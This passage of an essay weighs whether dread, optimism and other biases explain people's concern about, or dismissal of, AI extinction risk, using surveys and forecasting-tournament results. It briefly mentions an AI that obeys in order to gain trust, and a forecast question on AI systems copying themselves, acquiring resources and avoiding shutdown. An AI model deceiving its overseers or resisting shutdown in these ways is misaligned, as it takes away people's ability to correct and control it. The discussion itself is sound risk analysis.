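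Even if the bias is real, it may have little to do with extinction. Weinstein's students expected to do better than other people, which nobody can do in a catastrophe that kills everyone. This sort of optimism might lead someone to expect to survive a lesser disaster, but it wouldn't make the disaster itself seem less likely. Americans don't seem especially optimistic about humanity's chances either, since the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15% in the Rethink Priorities surveys.

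Optimism about one's own work is more relevant, at least for people who build AI. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) review biases that might affect judgments about AI safety, including the *illusion of control*, people's tendency to believe they have more control over outcomes than they do. They cite evidence that this illusion is stronger in stressful and competitive settings, and suggest that developers racing to release a product may overestimate how predictable their systems are. A developer who makes this mistake underestimates a danger to everyone, so this explanation doesn't depend on whether a bias about oneself extends to humanity.

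Davies and Roy-Stang offer this as a prediction and suggest a way to test it. People would play an online game with AI partners that follow instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had over each. Ratings well above the true figures would suggest that the illusion extends to AI. They acknowledge that the test would leave out the case that worries many safety researchers most, an AI that obeys in order to gain trust. They draw no conclusion about optimism and pessimism in general, because they find that both vary too much between people and situations.

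### Liking for a useful technology

If people judge a technology's risk by their overall feeling about it, those who expect great benefits from AI should tend to underrate its dangers. The replication of Finucane's experiment supports this prediction, since reading about a technology's benefits made people think it was safer.

Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected less benefit from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, but he worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the most benefit from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After he worked through the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits in much the same order, but the order of his worries had reversed. He now thinks this is to be expected, because a technology powerful enough to do great good will probably bring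 harder risks as well.

This is one man's recollection, and by the time he published it he was warning people about AI. But he has no obvious motive to invent an embarrassing phase in his past. His account also limits how much liking AI can explain, because his hopes for it stayed high even as he looked into the arguments and raised his estimate of the danger. Many of the people who now warn about AI, including Hubinger, work at companies that are building it.

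Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, came to worry about its dangers late in his career. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he wonders why neither he nor Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, had thought about the danger before. He says it is very hard on the ego to accept that decades of work might threaten humanity, and admits, "I didn't want to think too much about it". He thinks the same is probably true of others. A May 2023 headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denies having told the BBC this, but says that he did face a psychological challenge. He connects it to the puzzle of why generally rational colleagues with shared humanist values disagree so strongly about the danger.

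Bengio's testimony carries some weight because he is describing his own avoidance, not an opponent's. But he describes not thinking about the danger, and many people who dismiss the danger have thought about it a good deal. LeCun, for example, has argued publicly and at length that it is overstated. His reasons may be bad, and pride may have influenced them, but he hasn't avoided the subject. People who change their minds also tend to attribute their old opinion to psychology and their new one to evidence. A researcher who was once alarmed about AI and then lost interest could explain his earlier fear the same way.

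Some researchers who seemed unconcerned may also have kept quiet about their worries. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that admitting to worry was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective". Fear for their reputations would explain why these researchers kept quiet, but they may privately have thought catastrophe quite likely.

Academic experts may like AI more than the public does because they see less risk in it, so the evidence from AI itself has the same weakness as the evidence about fear. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest measuring how people's attitudes change after they see headlines, some putting the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and others promising cures for most diseases. Like Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, these would inform readers as well as affect their feelings.

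A more revealing experiment would give one group a very good AI assistant for a month and another group a clumsy one, then ask both how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A better assistant is, if anything, slight evidence that powerful AI is coming. If the people who used it gave lower estimates because they had grown fond of it, that would make it much more plausible that people dismiss the risk because they like AI.

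### Missing dread

Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, uses the affect heuristic to explain the public's calm about AI. Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that would give the world cheap, abundant energy but had a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next fifty years. He thinks most people would want to hold off. Hubinger gave AI a similar chance of killing everyone within ten years, yet the reaction was nothing like what one would expect. Wiggins thinks this is because "nuclear" makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, while many of them see AI as a mild convenience. He doubts that bland probabilities will change this, but thinks a long power cut or a serious data breach might.

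Wiggins doesn't discuss one difference between the two cases. His readers have to accept the 10% for the reactor because it is part of the story, while many people dispute Hubinger's estimate of 10%. Somebody who would refuse the reactor but isn't worried about AI may not believe Hubinger. Wiggins grants that some people are unconcerned because they find the claims preposterous, and he leaves aside whether the estimates are reasonable. Missing dread therefore only has to explain why people who accept a high probability aren't alarmed.

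Some people seem to give AI catastrophe a high probability without feeling much dread. Americans in the Rethink Priorities surveys gave high estimates but worried less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. This is probably the best evidence that dread can be missing in the case of AI, although some respondents may not have meant their numbers seriously. But someone who puts extinction at 15% isn't dismissing it as too unlikely to matter. Missing dread explains that person's inaction better than it would explain anyone's low estimate.

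The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) gives a broader account of why people neglect rare and extreme disasters. Nobody remembers such a disaster, so it doesn't come to mind. People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. And the threat of punishment deters people less than usual, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts and voters who might hold them responsible.

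Research on ordinary dangers supports the first two points. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study which found that people living on flood plains tended to worry only about floods no worse than the most severe one they had recently experienced. Dams and levees prevented the frequent small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the remaining floods did so much more damage that the yearly average rose. In another study, people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk of death from chlorinated drinking water, but only $15.23 when the risk was 600 times larger.

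In experiments, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues found that people who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it tend to choose as though rare outcomes were rarer than they are, partly because they often haven't seen the rare outcome yet. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the writer Nassim Taleb of an investment that pays $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2%. It loses $10.20 on average, but an investor has an even chance of being able to make the investment 34 times in a row without a loss.

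This research applies to extinction only indirectly, because nobody has experienced extinction, and people who only read about a small probability tend to give it too much weight rather than too little. People do have experience with AI, and on most days nothing terrible happens. They may be making the investor's mistake if they conclude from this that far more capable systems will be harmless too. Those who conclude only that today's systems are fairly safe agree with Hubinger, who rates the risk from present models as low.

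PauseAI also blames *normalcy bias*, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite signs of danger. According to an article it quotes, survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. PauseAI adds the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 but couldn't persuade the managers that it might explode. These examples are striking partly because a disaster did follow. Most people who finish an email during a fire alarm come to no harm. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the *Challenger*, which exploded because a seal failed. He argues that to prevent this, NASA would have had to act on every warning sign that looked as serious as the seal, without knowing which one mattered.

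Dismissal might also come from too much fear. Sunstein suggests in The New Republic that people may dismiss a worst case because they hate thinking about it. PauseAI says on the same page that superintelligence doesn't trigger any of our instinctive fears and that people deny the danger because acknowledging it is frightening. Each explanation may be true of some people, but a writer who can use either one can explain any dismissal, which makes the account nearly impossible to refute.

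PauseAI then lists the reasons people give for ignoring the scientists' warnings, such as that the scientists are a cult or want to attract funding. It says that these explanations are comforting, whereas "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous". This is Bulverism, aimed this time at dismissers. The page does reply to some of the rival explanations, for instance by saying that many of the scientists have nothing to gain, but it assumes that AI is dangerous.

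Sunstein's remedy for neglect is to remind people of cases where things did go wrong, which relies partly on probability neglect. That may be useful before a hurricane, when forecasters know roughly how likely the storm is to arrive and officials need people to leave. But with AI, the probability itself is in dispute, and people who hardly respond to a 15% risk would instead demand the same measures at 0.38% as at 15%.

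### Biases that can push either way

According to Davies and Roy-Stang, researchers have identified over 200 behavioural biases, sometimes giving the same bias several names. For their review, they kept biases that seemed relevant to AI safety and dropped those whose evidence or examples seemed weak. Several of those they kept could make a person either too worried or too calm.

| Bias | How it could raise someone's estimate of the danger | How it could lower it |
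|---|---|---|
| Judging by what comes easily to mind | The person has just seen a film about killer robots | The person has just seen a film in which AI is wonderful, or can recall no case of extinction |
| Believing what one hears repeatedly | Headlines keep predicting doom | Companies keep advertising that their products are safe |
| Following the group | Most of the person's colleagues expect catastrophe | Most of the person's colleagues play it down |
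| Seeing patterns too readily | A few failures look like proof that AI is uncontrollable | A run of successes looks like proof that it is safe |

One bias that Davies and Roy-Stang expect to make people too calm is the tendency to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. In a classic experiment, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were. Most preferred the first bet, although it wins 48% of the time and the second wins 52%. Davies and Roy-Stang reason that people will therefore underestimate the chance of losing control of AI, because many different events could cause it, each of them unlikely. Yudkowsky had earlier warned that detailed reassurances sound convincing even when humanity's survival depends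 on every detail holding.

But this error can also make people too worried. A sceptic can describe AI catastrophe as a chain of events in which somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to have harmful aims, it has to escape control, and it has to be able to kill everyone. Someone who overestimates the probability of such chains would then think catastrophe is more likely than it is. We can't tell from the bias alone whether it makes a person too worried or too calm, because that depends on which story she has in mind.

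### The dismissers' reply

Dismissers can reply that their view needs no special explanation. People disbelieve most startling forecasts, and they are usually right. Many dismissers also have arguments, as the optimistic podcast guests and Barnett and colleagues did. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration listened to concerned specialists for months and still disagreed. A laugh at a picnic or a reluctance to think about the subject would not explain their disagreement.

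Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe without being able to follow the technical arguments may still be reasoning sensibly. A commenter on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* suggested that people treat strangeness as a fairly direct and reliable sign that a claim is false, and see abstract reasoning as more prone to error and overconfidence. Someone who knows she is bad at checking long arguments has some reason to be wary when one leads to a bizarre conclusion.

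This reply answers anyone who treats dismissal as a symptom in itself. It is a weaker defence of dismissers as a group, because the least concerned specialists in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Someone who hasn't met the arguments can reasonably have no opinion, but calling catastrophe too unlikely to deserve attention is a claim about its probability, and a very low estimate needs support just as a high one does.

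Research on confidence is another reason to be cautious about very low figures. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, 81% at 1,000 to 1, and 90% at a million to 1 or more. The sceptics in the collaboration put AI catastrophe at 0.12%, which is odds of about 800 to 1 against it. Ordinary people who feel that sure are evidently wrong quite often, whatever made them feel sure. However, those sceptics were mostly superforecasters, whose confidence matches their accuracy much better than most people's. Their record is a good reason to take the 0.12% seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years.

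## Do the explanations of concern and of dismissal cancel out?

A reader who thinks that dread has raised some estimates of the danger, and that comfort or habit has lowered others, still has to form her own. She might decide that the two explanations cancel out and rely only on the first-order evidence. She might think they count more against concern, because an unprecedented disaster is improbable until somebody gives a good reason to expect it, so disbelief needs no psychological cause. She might think they count more against dismissal, because it is the comfortable view and often the profitable one. Or she might doubt that there is a general answer, since the public, engineers, safety researchers and forecasters are under different pressures.

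### Explaining one side or both

The reader in the earlier calculation started at 5% and heard only from people who were alarmed. Suppose she now also hears from well-informed people who are calm, and that the two sets of reports are independent. To use illustrative numbers again, the alarmed reports are four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and the calm reports are a quarter as probable. These ratios multiply to 1, so her estimate stays at 5%.

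Explaining the alarm by affect cut its ratio by a factor of 3.5, from 4 to about 1.14. If she explains the calm equally well, perhaps as fondness for technology, its ratio rises by the same factor, from 0.25 to 0.875.

| What she explains away | Ratio for the alarm | Ratio for the calm | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Only the alarm | 1.14 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| Only the calm | 4 | 0.875 | 15.6% |
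| Both | 1.14 | 0.875 | 5% |

Without learning anything about AI, someone who reads only essays about why researchers are frightened would end up at 1.5%, while someone who reads only essays about why their critics are complacent would end up at 15.6%, about ten times as high.

The reader who explains both sides returns to her earlier estimate of 5% only because the example is symmetrical. If the calm reports had a ratio of one half instead of a quarter, her estimate would be 9.5% before any debunking, and deciding that neither group's opinion was worth anything would lower it to 5%. In the symmetrical example, being unsure which side is biased doesn't return her to 5%. If she has heard both groups, is certain that exactly one of them is distorted, and thinks each is equally likely to be the distorted one, her estimate should be the average of 1.5% and 15.6%, or about 8.5%.

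Specialists' opinions are also unlikely to be fully independent, because people on both sides have read many of the same papers, watched the same systems, and followed each other's views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which future events would change their estimates. For each group, one of the most informative was whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because the peers would have learned something surprising, but they can't rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers. Either way, ten colleagues on either side who change their minds together provide much less evidence than ten independent reports.

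Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that motives unrelated to the evidence may have affected participants' beliefs, since eight weeks of discussion brought the groups so little closer. They did not measure these motives. So psychology may have influenced both sides, but the evidence gives no reason to think the influences were equal.

A minister who knows nothing about machine learning needs to know whether the explanations of concern and of dismissal are equally strong, because ignoring both the concerned and the dismissive would leave her with only her initial guess. A reader who can judge the arguments about AI catastrophe herself doesn't need to know this.

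### Does concern carry the burden of proof?

When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the collaboration on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that no technology had ever killed everyone, and that no cheap and easily copied technology had killed more than a million people. A sceptic only has to cite this record, while a concerned person has to explain why the future will be different. The commenter thought this might be why the concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps.

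Another commenter agreed but thought this weakened the case for concern, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade clever people chosen for their forecasting record, the commenter wrote, that is an extremely strong signal that it isn't good enough. A third wondered whether concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading.

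A sceptic can doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe without being complacent. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky explained why people react to some forecasts as "too wild". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for the collaboration. He was writing about AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, whether or not that future is a disaster. He thinks the reaction is reasonable at first, and that it usually means there is some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it very improbable. For example, someone who says that her start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the vast number of others whose founders hoped the same. The simple view supplies a starting probability, which evidence can then raise.

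But there is more than one simple view to start from. Karnofsky claimed that this may be the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the starting probability that this one is the most important is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below one in ten million. Another method uses only how long people have tried to build human-level AI, how much effort they have put in, and their lack of success by 2021. On the usual reckoning they began in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of the total effort. That method gives a 20% chance of success by 2100. These starting points are for closely related claims, yet they differ by a factor of more than a million. Feeling could therefore influence a person's choice to begin with a very low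 one.

The sceptics in the collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. When the concerned participants summarised their own position, they put first the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A commenter noticed that the sceptics had left this claim out of their summary of the same position. Each side apparently thought that the other's position depended on a long chain of events.

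Wherever people start, they still have to look at the evidence, and the sceptics had done so. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Since the sceptics already expected something unprecedented, they could not base their low estimate of catastrophe on the idea that unprecedented things don't happen. They gave other reasons, for instance that killing every human being would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

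A very low probability of catastrophe is itself a strong claim. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. To get there from 1%, someone would need evidence ten million times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. Humanity's survival so far isn't strong enough evidence. Karnofsky's longest estimate of that record is 50,000 centuries, and the simplest forecast from it would put the chance of extinction in the next century at about one in 50,000. Nearly all of those centuries also passed without computers, so surviving them is weak evidence about AI.

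Claire was unusual. The median sceptic gave about 0.1%, and many of the group thought their own figures worryingly high. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy as a 25% chance. So some of the sceptics were concerned about AI catastrophe. The burden of proof, which counts heavily against someone certain of doom, counts much less against someone who thinks a 1% chance is too high to ignore.

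### Is dismissal the comfortable view?

People sleep better if they think nothing terrible is coming, and a company can sell more of a product that customers believe is safe. If comfort and profit distort judgment, they seem more likely to lead people to dismiss AI catastrophe than to worry about it.

But raising the alarm also has rewards. It gets researchers into the newspapers, and Ball describes the story of AI destroying humanity as one that the industry has imposed. The commenter who distrusted long arguments thought that safety researchers had stronger motives for bias than superforecasters. If the researchers are right, they may be the most important people in history, and people have always found meaning in stories of salvation and damnation. A superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This comparison of the two groups seems fair, but it doesn't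 apply to an engineer with shares in an AI company, who could lose a great deal if the public decided that the risk was 3%.

In her book *Prophecy*, Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who doubts that the published probabilities mean much, attributes five features to every prediction, according to El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026). A prediction is a guess, incorporates desires, involves relations of power, has limits that nobody can overcome, and can do harm. In September 2026 she told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful", because what people want influences what they expect. She suspected that some people take the danger more seriously than others for many reasons, including their emotional intelligence, their sense of history and their appetite for risk. She added that technology executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they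 are, which would be a reason for them to worry too little.

Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises readers to ask four questions about a claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030: who is making it, whether an odd social setting has blinded that person, who gains if others believe it, and what data it rests on. She has in mind executives whose companies are about to sell shares to the public. Her questions apply equally to an executive who says that AI is safe.

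Véliz's principle doesn't show which side is right, though. If desire shapes every prediction, it shapes the accurate ones too, so finding it in a forecast is no evidence that the forecast is wrong. One would have to know how strong the desire was and in which direction it biased the forecast. Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones. She may be right, but the principle doesn't support her view, because it applies to superforecasters too. She also argues that panic over these forecasts increases risk, since frightened people freeze or hand power to those who promise safety. That would be a reason to publicise the forecasts less, but not to think them too high.

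### Different people, different pressures

Two 2026 surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that comfort explains less about the public and specialists than one might expect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the same panel predicted whether AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years would be good or bad.

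| Group | Expect a somewhat or very positive effect | Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 42.0% | 35% |
| AI experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |

The groups most hopeful about AI also expected the most harm from it, the opposite of what we would expect if liking AI made people think it safe. These are only three group averages, and an event that kills 50 people is far from extinction, so the affect heuristic could still shape judgments within each group. But a simpler explanation that fits the pattern is that people who expect a more powerful technology expect both more good and more harm from it. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, the public rated AI's impact by 2040 at 7.25 on average, and the other two groups rated it at about 8. If so, much of the public's calm comes from thinking that AI will have less impact.

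For engineers, unfamiliarity may matter more than comfort. The least concerned specialists in Field's survey were those who knew least about AI safety. Field mentions earlier research in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to more philosophical writing. Some of them may have ignored the case for concern because its style was unfamiliar, whether they found the subject frightening or dull.

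Safety researchers mostly chose the field because they already took the danger seriously, and they work with colleagues who share that view. The concerned participants in the collaboration were referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism movement, so they probably had friends and reading in common. Even so, their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. That is a reasonable response to first-order evidence, because a society that pays attention is more likely to protect itself.

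The sceptics in the collaboration, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and were more likely to meet deadlines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Traits like these could affect how much weight even someone who is neither fearful nor complacent gives to a strange argument, but they don't show which group weighs such arguments better.

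A reader therefore can't discount all worried people's estimates by one amount and all calm people's by another, because the same low estimate may come from a superforecaster who did 80 hours of work or from an engineer who has never heard the argument.

### What forecasting records can reveal

A record of past forecasts could show which way a group tends to be wrong without anyone guessing at motives. The best one comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related developments. By 2025, 38 of those questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

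| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so, and newer forecasts have also been too low. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the set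 contained only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to those AI had already solved. This objection weakens the example but has little effect on the broader pattern of underestimation. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. All three groups gave medians of between three and four hours. By 8 May a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

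The errors don't all go in the same direction. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025, in which forecasters were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

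Feelings explain only some of these forecasting errors. The hydrogen forecasts look like wishful thinking, as Véliz would expect, but people who want AI to succeed should overestimate its progress, and the forecasters underestimated it. People who dread AI might underestimate its progress out of hope, yet the superforecasters, who are the less worried group, underestimated it most. A habit of expecting slow change fits the errors better. It would also explain why the superforecasters were less wrong than the experts about hydrogen, where change really was slow. That habit usually makes forecasts more accurate. On the questions resolved so far, a rule that always predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster.

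A reader could therefore discount the superforecasters' calm about AI somewhat, because their record shows that they have expected too little from it. She could do so without claiming that they were in denial. The superforecasters have also been correcting this habit themselves. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average rating of AI's eventual impact by about twice as much as the experts did.

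### From capability to catastrophe

It doesn't follow that their estimate of catastrophe is too low by a similar amount. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy so far on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

One reason is that the two sides mostly agree that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic already gave it a 90% chance by 2100. If that sceptic's 0.12% estimate depends entirely on such AI arriving, becoming certain of its arrival would raise the estimate only to 0.13%. The two sides disagree about what happens afterwards, such as whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals and whether society will respond in time, and scores on programming problems are weak evidence about either.

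Views about timing can still affect estimates of the risk. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an expert accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall estimate should be 4%. If her poor record persuades her to raise the 25% to 75%, her estimate should rise to 8%. It can't go above 10% unless she also changes her view of what powerful AI would do.

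An error about the present can matter more than one about the future. In a memo on AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities. The institute also found that the experts were underestimating what existing systems could do. By her own reasoning, an expert who learns that one of those capabilities already exists should raise her estimate at once.

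Records of forecasts about harm would help show whether feelings distort estimates of danger. People misled by dread should predict too many AI disasters, and people misled by comfort too few. Some suitable questions now exist, including one about losses from cybercrime. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the panel's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many other things affect cybercrime, so one year's total will prove little, but the results of a series of such questions would show whether the worried or the calm forecasters were further off.

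The collaboration makes a more direct test possible. Its participants said how they would react if evaluators found by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and said that if it did not happen, the estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Both changes are modest, and neither would bring the groups close together. But if one group revises its estimate as promised and the other finds reasons not to, that will be a better basis for deciding whom to discount than speculation about what either group wanted to believe.
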